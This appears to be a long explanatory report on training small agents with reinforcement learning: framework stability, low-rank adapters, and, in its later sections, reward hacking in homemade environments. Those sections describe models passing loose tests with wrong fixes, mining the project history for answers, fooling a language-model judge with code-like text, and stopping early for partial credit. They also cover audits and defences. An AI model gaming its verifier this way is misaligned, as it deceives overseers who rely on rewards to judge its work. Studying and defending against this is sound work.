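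With all the system repairs in place, the adapted Prime-RL example still collapsed, and so did the version with only the first rule about rewards. The paper also mentions a rerun with the raw-token check that stayed below 60%. That is hard to reconcile with the 96%, because the paper describes the successful recipe as the same check plus the same repairs. Perhaps the rerun applied the check without the earlier rule. Luck may also have played a part, since most of the comparisons used only one random seed. The experiment on the 160 tasks also didn't test the three system repairs separately, so it doesn't show which of them an amateur most needs.

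### How much the test says about the frameworks

It would be unfair to conclude that Prime-RL and SkyRL don't work. The Prime-RL example was written for a model with 30 billion weights, and Liu and colleagues admit that such differences limit what an adapted version can show about the original. They tuned their own recipe on these 160 tasks until it succeeded, but didn't do the same for the two examples. They also built Arctic-SWE on Prime-RL, so the framework can support a stable run with a changed recipe.

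Amateurs, though, will realistically have to adapt a published example, since few people will train exactly its model on exactly its tasks. They will start as Liu and colleagues did, by taking the nearest example and changing the names. Of two such attempts by specialists, one collapsed and the other caused a scare.

The repetition is realistic too. A large laboratory rarely shows its model the same task dozens of times, but the shop owner has only a few hundred past requests. With 300 requests and 32 per update, she goes through the whole set about eleven times in 100 updates.

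### From the stress test to real benchmarks

The researchers then trained the same model on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks, without changing the tasks or their tests. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose from 47.4% to 62.0% after 340 updates and 43,520 rollouts. FrogNano, a project that trained the same model on tasks generated during training, reported 61.5% with a budget of 256,000 rollouts. The recipe reached a similar score with about a sixth of the rollouts, although the two projects used different harnesses and settings.

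The 62.0% slightly overstates the model's ability, because the researchers used SWE-bench Verified to choose the best version of the weights and the sampling settings. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that they reserved for testing, the score rose from 25.0% to 38.3%, a large gain for a model with four billion weights.

After an audit had removed many faulty training tasks, the four-billion-weight model reached 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified and a nine-billion-weight model reached 65.7%. Measured with fixed settings, the smaller model peaked at 64.2% after 250 updates and fell to 55.6% by update 450, while the training reward hardly moved. To save time, the software had stopped training the model on any task it solved in all eight attempts, but kept counting those tasks as solved in the reward curve. When the researchers retested a sample of those tasks, the average reward had dropped from about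 0.95 at update 350 to 0.85 at update 500. The larger model showed no such decline.

So even with the repaired system, the curve looked healthy while the model got worse, and someone who kept only the final weights would have lost half of the improvement.

### What an amateur can inherit

The stress test may be the most useful part of the paper, because it needs no theory and an amateur can run it on any task that has a verifier. On short tasks it might take an afternoon, but on long ones it takes as much time and computing as a real run. A 500-update run on the Arctic-SWE server took about 70 hours, with more than 200 sandboxes sharing the server's spare processors and memory. Liu and colleagues estimate that renting separate sandboxes for that time would cost between $1,709 and $14,718, excluding GPUs.

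Many settings also carry over, at least as a starting point. In tests on the larger collection, averaging the update over all tokens scored 3.4 points higher than averaging within each rollout first. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation scored 1.7 points higher, which could be chance, but the run that kept the division also became unstable later. The clearest warning concerns penalties for long rollouts, which an amateur might add to save money. The penalties raised the score to 60.0% at first, but 100 updates later it had fallen to 20.3%.

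Some of the faults don't arise in a small project. Libraries such as ART alternate between generating rollouts and training on one GPU, so there are no other engines to balance and the weights don't change during a rollout. This is slower, but the difference matters little when rollouts take seconds. Rounding differences, template faults and lenient parsers remain, though a library can handle the first two for models its developers have checked.

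Switching to a different model means redoing some of the work. The raw-token check in Arctic-SWE looks for the tags that Qwen3.5 uses, so a model with another format needs a new check. The 32-bit fix applies to a running memory that many models don't have, and those models may have sensitive spots of their own. In a framework like Miles, a new model usually needs a corrected template and a small piece of code. This takes about an hour for someone who knows where to look, but much longer for someone who doesn't know that the problem exists.

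Changing the harness is riskier, because the harness determines what the model reads and what counts as a valid turn. Snowflake tested its recipe with one minimal harness and leaves production harnesses, including its own, to future work. FrogNano's score fell from 61.5% to 56.4% when its model ran in a different harness, even without further training. The rule against hints may not be universal either. Liu and colleagues cite another project that trained successfully with hints, and say their strict rules are not a general prescription.

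A rule that helps with one task can also be harmful in another. In the stress test, repeating a tool call ended the rollout with a reward of 0, which discouraged the model from looping. The researchers switched this rule off in their longest runs. A refund agent should look up an order again if the first request timed out. If the shop owner copies the rule from the published recipe, she trains the model to give up after the first failure, and the framework will not report an error.

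## Can low-rank adapters bring the work within reach of consumer hardware?

A high-end gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Training all the weights of a seven-billion-weight model can take more than 100 gigabytes, according to *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026). Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) closes most of this gap by training only a small set of added weights. It's less clear whether this works as well as training all the weights, and whether a gaming card can then produce enough rollouts.

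### How an adapter works

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

The rank, r, sets how thin B and A are. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W and a rank of 32, B is 4,096 × 32 and A is 32 × 4,096. Their product is the same size as W, but the trainer adjusts only 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The drawback is that every change to W has to be a combination of the same 32 patterns. The constant α controls the strength of the adapter, and many recipes set it to 32. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first update.

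### Where the memory goes

Full training commonly takes 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that the optimizer uses to choose the size of each step. With an adapter, the original weights need no gradients or averages. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, count 87 million trained numbers in a rank-32 adapter for Qwen3 8B, which come to about 1.4 GB at 16 bytes each. For a model with eight billion weights, that gives:

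| | Full training | Adapter, 16-bit model | Adapter, 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Gradients, precise copy and averages | 112 GB | – | – |
| Adapter, with its own gradients and averages | – | 1.4 GB | 1.4 GB |
| Total | 128 GB | about 17 GB | about 5 GB |

The last column describes QLoRA, which rounds each frozen weight to one of 16 values and keeps the adapter at higher precision. The rounding works because the frozen weights never have to change. A typical update is far too small to move a 4-bit weight to the next value, so training those weights directly would rarely change them.

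The table leaves out the memory that reinforcement learning adds. The engine's cache grows with every token of a rollout. Unsloth calculates that a 20,000-token rollout takes 2.5 GB of this cache with Llama 3.1 8B, so eight at once take 20 GB. The training step also needs the model's score for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary at every position in a rollout. Two copies of these scores for eight such rollouts would take 78 GB, nearly five times as much as the model.

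Training libraries can save memory by computing the scores in pieces, which reduces the 78 GB to about 10 GB. They can also use gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results that the trainer needs from every layer to compute gradients, and recalculates the rest. Unsloth's version also moves stored results to the computer's ordinary memory, which saves 52 GB in the same example and makes training about 1% slower.

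Because the base weights are frozen, the engine and the trainer can also save memory by sharing one copy. Unsloth's *Memory Efficient RL* describes the usual arrangement on an 80 GB card, in which each program has its own 16 GB copy of the weights and 24 GB of working space. Sharing the weights frees 16 GB. The programs also take turns, so the engine can clear its cache before the trainer starts, and each has 64 GB of working space during its turn.

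Unsloth estimates that the eight-rollout example needs 54.3 GB of memory in total, compared with 510.8 GB for a standard implementation. The lower figure includes the cache for only one rollout, and generating all eight at once would bring it to about 72 GB. The comparison also overstates Unsloth's advantage, because Hugging Face's software can now compute the scores in pieces too.

### What fits on one card

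Unsloth's rule of thumb for 4-bit training is one gigabyte of GPU memory per billion weights, with at least four times as much for 16-bit. An eight-billion-weight model therefore needs about 8 GB in 4-bit or at least 32 GB in 16-bit, plus more for long texts. In Unsloth's *Reinforcement Learning GRPO with 7x Longer Context*, a 24 GB card handles 32,000 tokens with a 4-bit model of this size, and an 80 GB H100 handles 110,000. A refund conversation fits easily on the smaller card, but the programming rollouts in the Arctic-SWE experiments, at up to 131,000 tokens, would not fit on either.

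Some of the most impressive figures come from settings that are unsuitable for training. Unsloth measured several of its maximum lengths with only two rollouts per task, the minimum for GRPO. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, a group of two contains both a success and a failure in only 42% of cases, compared with 94% for a group of eight. The engine can generate the eight rollouts a few at a time to save memory, but that takes longer.

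For most amateurs, time is therefore the tighter limit. Unsloth expects a small model to generate about 4,000 tokens per second on a 40 GB A100, a data-centre card, and about 300 on the older T4 that Google offers for free. Suppose a run needs 4,800 rollouts, as Zhai and Wang's did, and the model writes 3,000 tokens in each. Generating them would take one hour on the A100 and more than 13 on the T4, not counting time spent waiting for tools.

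An adapter barely speeds up a training run. Each training pass takes about two thirds of the computation of a pass in full training, but rollouts took about 95% of the time in Zhai and Wang's runs. Switching from full training to an adapter would have saved them roughly 2% of the total time.

### Does an adapter learn as much?

The best-known argument that adapters lose little comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by a company that sells adapter training. It concerns how much information a rollout contains. In its simplest form, the update from one rollout is a product:

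update = advantage × direction that makes the rollout more likely

The software could calculate the direction from the model and the text it wrote alone, without running the verifier, so only the advantage carries information about what the task requires. If the verifier can only pass or fail a rollout, the advantage carries at most one bit of that information, even when the rollout is thousands of tokens long. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, every token of an example provides roughly one bit to learn from.

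In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of information, or one bit per attempt. The smallest ordinary adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, at rank 1, has about three million numbers. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits in each, so this adapter could hold about six million bits. For the shop owner, 100 updates, each with 32 requests and eight rollouts per request, would supply at most 25,600 bits.

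The company's experiments supported this. With Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak performance as full training. With Qwen3 8B on harder problems, the learning curves were almost identical at every rank. The researchers tried a range of learning rates for each setting and compared results at the best ones. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the work in its library, reports that a rank-1 adapter on a three-billion-weight model matched the reward from full training over 500 steps, though reward during training is weaker evidence than a held-out test.

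*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, an extreme form of low-rank adapter that can make every layer share the same few trained numbers. Training just 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised a seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached only 83%.

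Part of the 15-point gain may come from learning the expected answer format. Under a different training and testing setup in the same paper, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised this to 91.8%. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the model scored 40.3% before training, 53.2% with 196 trained numbers and 55.2% with full training. But with a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, training 196 numbers achieved only 29% of the gain from full training.

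So few numbers can't contain much mathematics, so training most likely brings out an ability the model already had. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems before. An amateur whose base model lacks that ability shouldn't expect the same result.

### Where the argument fails

Counting bits shows how much an adapter has to store, but not whether training will find the right values. An adapter of rank 128 can represent everything that one of rank 1 can, so by this argument it should never do worse. Kazakov and Javat found that it can do far worse. They trained Qwen3 8B once through 5,399 hard mathematics problems at eight ranks:

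| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

These runs used 64 rollouts per update. With 128 rollouts, rank 64 also failed, falling to 8.7%, and a second random seed gave almost the same result. Thinking Machines Lab had used the same base model at rank 128 without a collapse. The two teams differed in several ways. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate for all ranks, as a beginner would, while Thinking Machines Lab searched for the best one each time, and this difference probably matters a lot. Keeping the learning rate constant throughout training worked for Thinking Machines Lab but made every method collapse in Kazakov and Javat's setup, so they had to start with a low rate, raise it, and then gradually reduce it.

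Results on small models suggest the opposite. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti trained each of five models with at most 1.5 billion weights for up to 24 hours on one 48 GB card, at a cost of about $7. The models learned little at rank 8. At rank 256, the best model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 28.9% to 40.0%, but two other models collapsed. The best model had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning elsewhere, and Khan and colleagues think it was mainly adjusting to their reward. Their runs had fewer than 300 updates, so rank 8 may have needed a higher learning rate. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) found only a small loss at rank 1, which scored 40.5% compared with 42.5% for a standard adapter. Some methods that train even fewer numbers did clearly worse.

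A rank between 8 and 32 is therefore a sensible starting point for a model of around eight billion weights. But nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics problems that the model answers in a single response, without tools. Kazakov and Javat also tried logic puzzles, where a rank-8 adapter scored 11.8% and full training scored 19.1%. They ran this test once and didn't tune each method, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The result is still a reason not to assume that findings from mathematics apply to agents.

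The one-bit argument also applies less well to the way people train agents in practice. A verifier that gives partial credit supplies more than one bit of information per rollout, although still very little. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning is a bigger exception because it can use up an adapter's capacity, and it made a large difference in several of the agent experiments on stability. Hugging Face recommends rank 256 for supervised fine-tuning and 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning, so a beginner who wants to use the same adapter for both has to compromise on rank.

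But if the model learns so little from each rollout, training requires a great many rollouts, and an adapter doesn't reduce that number.

### Two agents trained with adapters

Two companies that sell training data have published results for agents. In October 2026, one of them, Surge AI, reported training a rank-32 adapter on Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese coding model with a trillion weights (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*). Experts wrote the 1,700 training tasks. In 1,000 of them the model changed an existing program, and in the other 700 it worked on a command line. The reward was the share of required checks that passed, or zero if the model broke something that had worked before. The run went through the tasks about once, with eight rollouts per task and no supervised fine-tuning.

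| Benchmark | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

This meets the standard for a general agent, and two of the six benchmarks used a harness that the model had not trained with. The researchers also decided in advance to test the final version of the weights, so they could not pick a lucky checkpoint. The results on individual benchmarks are less certain. The researchers tested the trained model once per benchmark, took the starting scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 from public sources, and left eight failed runs out of the Terminal-Bench 3 score. The gain on SWE-Marathon is four extra tasks. Across the six benchmarks, though, the improvement is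 too large to be chance.

The run used 64 H200 GPUs, with about nine terabytes of memory in total. Full training would have needed 16 terabytes, at 16 bytes per weight, so the adapter again reduced the memory required substantially. The run still needed far more memory than a gaming card has.

Scale's experiment is closer to what a small team could try. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-32 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks involving tools such as calendars, email and customer databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, judged each rollout against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of essential criteria met. On MCP Atlas, a benchmark of similar tasks, the share of tasks scoring at least 0.75 rose from 7.7% to 17.3%, and the share scoring at least 0.5 rose from 15.8% to 31.9%. The model learned to repeat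 fewer tool calls and to stop when it had finished.

Scale doesn't state its hardware, but a 14-billion-weight model would fit on one rented card. Unsloth tested a model of this size on a single H100 with eight rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens. The 3,000 tasks and their criteria are harder to copy, since producing such material is Scale's business.

Neither company trained the same model in full for comparison. Their results show that an adapter can improve an agent substantially, but not how much more full training would have achieved.

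### The decisions that remain

With an adapter, an amateur usually doesn't have to split a model across several GPUs, which is one of the more specialised jobs in training. Adapters also make mistakes easier to undo, because saved copies are small. At 16 bits, a rank-32 adapter for Qwen3 8B takes about 175 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the whole model, so keeping a copy from every tenth update takes very little disk space. The amateur can then return to an earlier copy if the model gets worse while its reward curve stays flat, as happened with the smaller Arctic-SWE model.

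In exchange, adapters add settings to get right. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for an adapter is about ten times the best rate for full training, and perhaps 15 times for runs of under about 100 updates. Someone who copies the rate from a full-training recipe will see a nearly flat curve and may conclude that the task is too hard. Even a rate from an adapter recipe may not transfer. Hugging Face's guide uses 0.00001 for its main comparison and 0.00005 for a different model in its sample script. The constant α also matters, because a larger α produces larger changes at the same learning rate.

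Choosing which layers to adapt is easier, although older advice can mislead. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, which combine information from different parts of the text, and many later projects did the same. Thinking Machines Lab got clearly worse results that way, including in reinforcement learning, and increasing the rank didn't make up for it. One setting in Hugging Face's library applies the adapter to all the large matrices.

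Newer kinds of adapter are risky. PiSSA, for example, starts from the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that reinforcement learning tends to avoid these directions. PiSSA brought no clear gain over LoRA and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates.

The faults that are hardest to notice come from merging the adapter into the model, which means adding B × A to the original weights once and storing the sum. Morris and colleagues had to do this for every round of rollouts, because vLLM didn't support ranks below 4 or their new type of adapter. The merged weights are rounded, so the engine and the trainer compute slightly different probabilities, and the team needed the correction for this mismatch. Rounding can also erase small changes. In BF16, a weight of 1 is still 1 after the adapter adds 0.003. An adapter for a 4-bit model was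 trained on rounded weights, so it may also behave differently on the originals.

The shop owner can also leave the adapter out by accident. Khan and colleagues tested two of their models on three competitions, with three scores for each. All 18 scores matched the untrained models to within 0.1 points, although both models had improved on an easier test during training. Running the tests without the adapters would give the same numbers, and a trained model rarely reproduces its old scores so closely. Khan and colleagues suggest instead that the models needed more training. The shop owner can check for a missing adapter in a minute by switching off random sampling, giving the model the same request with and without the adapter, and comparing the replies.

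## Do homemade environments reward what their builders intend?

Even a run that goes smoothly trains the model to earn whatever the verifier rewards. Suppose the owner of the web shop writes a verifier that checks whether an order's status reads "refunded" at the end of a rollout. The model can pass by issuing the refund, but it can also pass by changing the status without returning any money. She may never think to test for this, because none of her staff would do it.

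### Why flaws survive testing and surface in training

If the model takes a particular shortcut in one rollout out of 1,000, an owner who reads 50 rollouts before training has about a 5% chance of seeing it. A run of 100 updates, with 32 requests per update and eight rollouts per request, produces 25,600 rollouts. The shortcut would be rewarded about 26 times in that run, even if it never became more common.

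GRPO can quickly make a shortcut more common because it reinforces rare successes most strongly. This effect is greatest on hard requests, where legitimate attempts rarely succeed.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when shortcuts crowd out correct answers. Let g be the probability that the model answers correctly, and h the probability that it gives a wrong answer the verifier accepts. The average reward is g + h, so training raises the sum without regard to how it divides. In the simplest case, the model chooses among one correct answer, one accepted wrong answer and one rejected answer. The general formula then reduces to:

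rate of change of ln(h / g) = (1 − g − h) × (h − g)

Whichever of the two is more common increases its lead. If the model starts with 30% correct answers and 10% shortcuts, the right-hand side is 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.12, so the shortcut falls further behind correct answers.

Grading errors do more harm in real models, because an update for one task also changes how the model handles other tasks. Moya and colleagues simulated one set of weights serving many prompts and varied the initial share of accepted answers that were wrong. When that share was 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

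They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint, which was an answer with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers designed the task to produce this effect, so the numbers don't predict what happens on ordinary tasks.

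They also prove that a training record looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, which is more worrying for an amateur. Charts of rewards, probabilities or gradients can't show whether the answers are right without some outside knowledge of what is correct. The shop owner has that knowledge, but she has to read the rollouts to use it.

### Common faults in homemade rewards

Loose tests are the best-documented fault. Liu and colleagues, who developed the Arctic-SWE training recipe, describe a task that requires renaming a class in a software library. The tests check little more than whether the new name exists, so a one-line patch that makes the new name an alias for the old one passes all 20 tests without renaming the class. Programmers usually write such tests when they already have the right fix, so they have little reason to think about wrong ones.

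Tests can also be too strict. In another task, a program's help text leaves out one of its options. The obvious fix is to add the option to the printed text, but this earns no reward because the test passes only if a particular function returns the text instead of printing it. The model then learns to avoid a correct solution.

Builders can also mistakenly leave the answer where the agent can find it. Coding tasks for agents usually come with the project's full history, which can include the later change that fixed the bug the agent is asked to fix. When Snowflake left this history in place in one run with a nine-billion-weight model, the share of rollouts in which the agent searched it rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps. The shop owner could make the same mistake by copying her whole database into the environment, including the refunds that her staff later issued for the same requests.

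Language models used as judges can accept bad answers in ways that are hard to foresee. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built *Gaia2*, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated smartphone, and also used its verifier as a training reward. In the verifier, code checks exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model judges the wording of messages. In the search tasks, where the agent only has to send the user an answer, the model being trained learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex text that looked like program code. The judge accepted these messages even though they didn't answer the question. The researchers stopped this by adding a general check of the message's style.

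Partial credit can train an agent to stop before finishing its task. Suppose a refund agent earns 0.3 for finding the right order and 1 for a correct refund, but nothing if it refunds the wrong amount. If the model gets the amount right in 20% of attempts, trying earns 0.2 on average, while finding the order and stopping earns 0.3. GRPO would train the model to stop. The owner could fix this by giving the 0.3 whether or not the refund is right, so that trying never earns less than stopping. The audits described below contain no real example of this problem, since nearly all their tasks are pass or fail.

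Finally, the scoring code may skip a necessary step. Liu and colleagues found a task about inverting black-and-white images in which the deciding test calls the function but ignores the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged earns full reward. The AWS engineers whose verifier never ran the model's code made a similar mistake. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports another in its own audit software, which applied only the parts of a patch that fitted and still ran the tests, without an error message.

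### How many professional environments can be exploited?

Liu and colleagues ran the largest audit. They started with 21,099 programming tasks from three public collections and kept the 17,861 whose tests fail before the correct fix and pass after it, which is the standard check. That check doesn't involve running the tests on wrong fixes, so the researchers gave an AI agent each task, its tests and its correct fix, and had the agent write plausible wrong fixes and score them with the same code that computes the training reward.

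On 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong fix earned full reward. On another 3,143, the tests rejected a correct solution because it differed from the official one. Removing these tasks and others with different defects left 7,500. The 30% figure may be too high because, although the rewards came from running the code, only a model judged which fixes were wrong. It may also be too low because the agent could have missed wrong fixes that would pass the tests.

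Rajan examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified more closely. A model wrote patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem, and Rajan then ran each patch that passed alongside the official fix on further inputs. A patch counted as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the official fix. This check matters because the first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported 14 exploitable tasks, but on three of them the supposed exploit turned out to be the correct fix, which leaves 11 of 49.

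A third audit covers work on the command line, such as configuring a server. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,860 tasks without showing them the verifier's code. According to a judging model, they found shortcuts in 409 of the tasks. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no false alarms. Some tasks had several unrelated weaknesses. In one, the agent had to set up a virtual display, but agents could pass by using fake software packages, a fake process, or a fake program that printed the expected answer.

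| Audit | Tasks | Attacker | Exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 17,861 programming tasks | Qwen3.8-27B, shown the tests and the full correct fix | 30% |
| Rajan | 49 from SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4, shown the tests and part of the fix | 22% |
| Rajan | The same 49 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown the same | 58% |
| Rajan | The same 49 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown only the tests | 32% |
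| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 command-line tasks | Three models, shown neither tests nor fix | 22% |

The three rows for the same 49 tasks show that the rate depends heavily on the attacker, not just on the tests. A stronger model more than doubled the rate, and hiding the correct fix from that model then cut it nearly in half. The rate also depends on the definition, since the 58% falls to 22% if a patch counts only when it fails on a case that the task description mentions.

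Tasks can remain exploitable even after careful repair. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then tried to exploit 100 tasks from the repaired version, with at most two attempts at each, and succeeded on 23.

### From exploitable to exploited

Unlike these attackers, a model in training is not instructed to cheat, and most of its successes may be legitimate even when a shortcut exists. Rajan used three public collections of rollouts that had passed their tests to estimate how often ordinary rollouts earn their reward with a wrong fix. In a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, 9 of 384 rewarded rollouts (2.3%) were wrong. The rates were 5.4% in a collection from R2E-Gym and 6.9% in the SWE-smith collection.

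Part of the difference between the collections comes from the method. In the two with higher rates, the audit left out fixes identical to the official one, which removes some of the correct fixes. In Open-SWE-Traces, a fix counted as wrong only if two screening models and a stricter review all judged it wrong. Eight more cases were flagged by only one of the screening models, and counting them all would raise the rate to 4.4%. Models made all these judgements, and no person checked them.

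On the DeepSWE benchmark, Rajan could exploit 9 of 112 tasks (8%). But when five leading models were simply trying to do well, the audit confirmed only 12 wrong solutions among the 1,344 that passed (0.9%). An optimist could reasonably conclude that many flaws are harmless in practice.

But none of these counts tracks a single model through hundreds of updates. Snowflake's run did, and a habit first found in one rollout in twenty spread to almost all of them. The kind of flaw probably explains much of the difference. Exploiting a loose test usually takes a different wrong fix for each task, so learning one doesn't help much with the next. Searching the history works the same way on task after task, and every success reinforces it.

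This is a problem for homemade environments. A collection of real software faults has thousands of separate test suites, while the shop owner has one verifier for all her requests. If that verifier accepts a changed status when no payment was made, the same shortcut works on every request, and the model has to discover it only once.

The base model also affects the risk. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid the answers to text games in a folder that the player could search, and tested 12 models without training them. Across three games, the models opened the answer file in 12.7% of sessions on average, with rates ranging from 0 to 56%. In a separate test, most models used shortcuts more often as the games got harder. The shop owner can pick a model that solves many of her requests honestly before training, so that it has less to gain from cheating.

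### What a faulty reward costs

A model may pick up a few wrong habits from loose tests and still improve. To measure how much loose tests hurt training, Liu and colleagues had an agent strengthen them, then trained the same model twice on 4,889 of the affected tasks, once with the old tests and once with the new ones. The model scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps with the new tests, but never got above 55.5% in 350 steps with the old ones.

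Someone choosing between the two runs by their training success would have picked the worse model, which was trained with the old tests. By step 250, that model had succeeded on every attempt at 40.9% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% for the model trained with the stronger tests.

The damage is sometimes smaller. Rajan cites an experiment on short Python exercises in which leaky tests changed the held-out score by only 0.20 points. Those exercises are much simpler than repairs to real software, where a wrong fix can take many forms. The Arctic-SWE comparison also used a single run for each set of tests, so part of the gap could be luck, though the model trained with the stronger tests scored higher at every checkpoint.

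### Defences a small team can manage

These audits all cover environments that professionals built, so they don't measure how often beginners' verifiers fail. Beginners will probably miss more flaws, since they have less practice imagining how a program might cheat. But they have an advantage if their task is narrow. The shop owner can compare the final state of her copied database with the correct one, which is easier than deciding whether unfamiliar software works.

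The easiest defence is to give the verifier wrong answers on purpose. Rajan took the correct outputs of 40 scientific tasks, damaged them in simple ways, such as adding noise, shuffling rows or deleting values, and ran the graders on them. Five graders accepted an output they should have rejected, and earlier attacks by AI models had found none of these flaws. This method needs no language model and very little theory. The shop owner could try a refund to the wrong customer, a double refund, a refund of one cent, and no refund at all. She should also try a few unusual but correct solutions to check that the verifier isn't too strict. Froger and colleagues tested their verifier in a similar way, but warn that such tests catch only behaviour that someone has anticipated.

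Reading rollouts during training catches some of the rest. If 2.3% of the rewarded rollouts are wrong, reading 20 of them gives a 37% chance of seeing at least one wrong rollout, and reading 100 gives a 90% chance. If a shortcut has spread to half of them, five are almost always enough to see one. Reading a few successful rollouts every ten updates is therefore better than reading a large batch once before the run. In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues marked a random quarter of the accepted answers as right or wrong and used the marks to correct the updates. Correctness reached 95.2%, compared with 2.2% without the marks. Most amateurs would struggle to program this change to the training method, but they can get some of the same benefit by stopping the run, repairing the verifier and restarting from weights saved before the shortcut spread.

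Hidden tests help for the same reason, since they add information that the reward lacks. After finding wrong solutions to eight DeepSWE tasks, Rajan wrote new tests and ran them on all 437 solutions that had passed the old tests for those tasks. The new tests rejected 31, including 19 that nobody had suspected. The shop owner could keep one or two checks out of the reward, such as whether the payment record matches the order. If the reward rises and the hidden check doesn't improve, she should look at the rollouts before continuing.

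Cutting off the network and deleting old answers works very well against shortcuts that rely on them. Liu and colleagues ran 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro with an agent that could reach both the network and the project's history, and it took a shortcut in 19 of them. After they blocked access to both, they found no shortcuts in another 60 trials, and the score fell from 65% to 50%. The downside was small: a few tasks in their other benchmark could no longer run without the network. Telling the model not to cheat works less well. In the text games, Roth and colleagues found that an explicit ban reduced cheating but didn't end it.

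The verifier should also run where the agent cannot touch it. Zeng and colleagues copied only the files that each task asked for into a fresh sandbox and scored them there. On 102 command-line tasks, this cut the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 from 70% to 30%. They then had a weaker model attack the verifiers repeatedly while another instance of it repaired each weakness, which reduced the rate to 12%. The success rate of honest attempts fell only from 93% to 91%. However, when the attacker could read the repaired verifier's code, it succeeded 63% of the time. A model in training doesn't see the code, but it learns from the verifier's verdicts on thousands of attempts, so the risk may lie between 12% and 63%. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the repairs reduce cheating during training.

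When a task needs a language model as judge, the best protection is to limit what the model judges. Froger and colleagues compared two verifiers on 450 hand-labelled runs. When a language model judged everything, only 53% of the runs it accepted had actually succeeded. When code checked the exact details and the same model judged only the wording, 99% of the accepted runs had succeeded.

An amateur can also ask an AI model to look for weaknesses, which costs little. Rajan paid about $10 for three rounds of attacks on the 49 tasks. Repairs need more care. A model wrote new tests to block the exploits, but 62% of those that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix, so they would have penalized correct work. In one round, a model acting as judge rated seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The shop owner can check a proposed repair by running it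 on one refund she knows is right and on the wrong one that passed before.

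## Are the gains reported from small-scale training real?

Suppose the shop owner's model handles 70 of her 100 held-out requests correctly, up from 50 before training. That gain could still mean very little, because she may have given the original model a worse prompt, picked the best of ten saved versions after seeing their test scores, or trained several times and kept the luckiest run. In 2025, several research teams found that errors like these accounted for some of the gains specialists had published.

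### Scores that rose with random rewards

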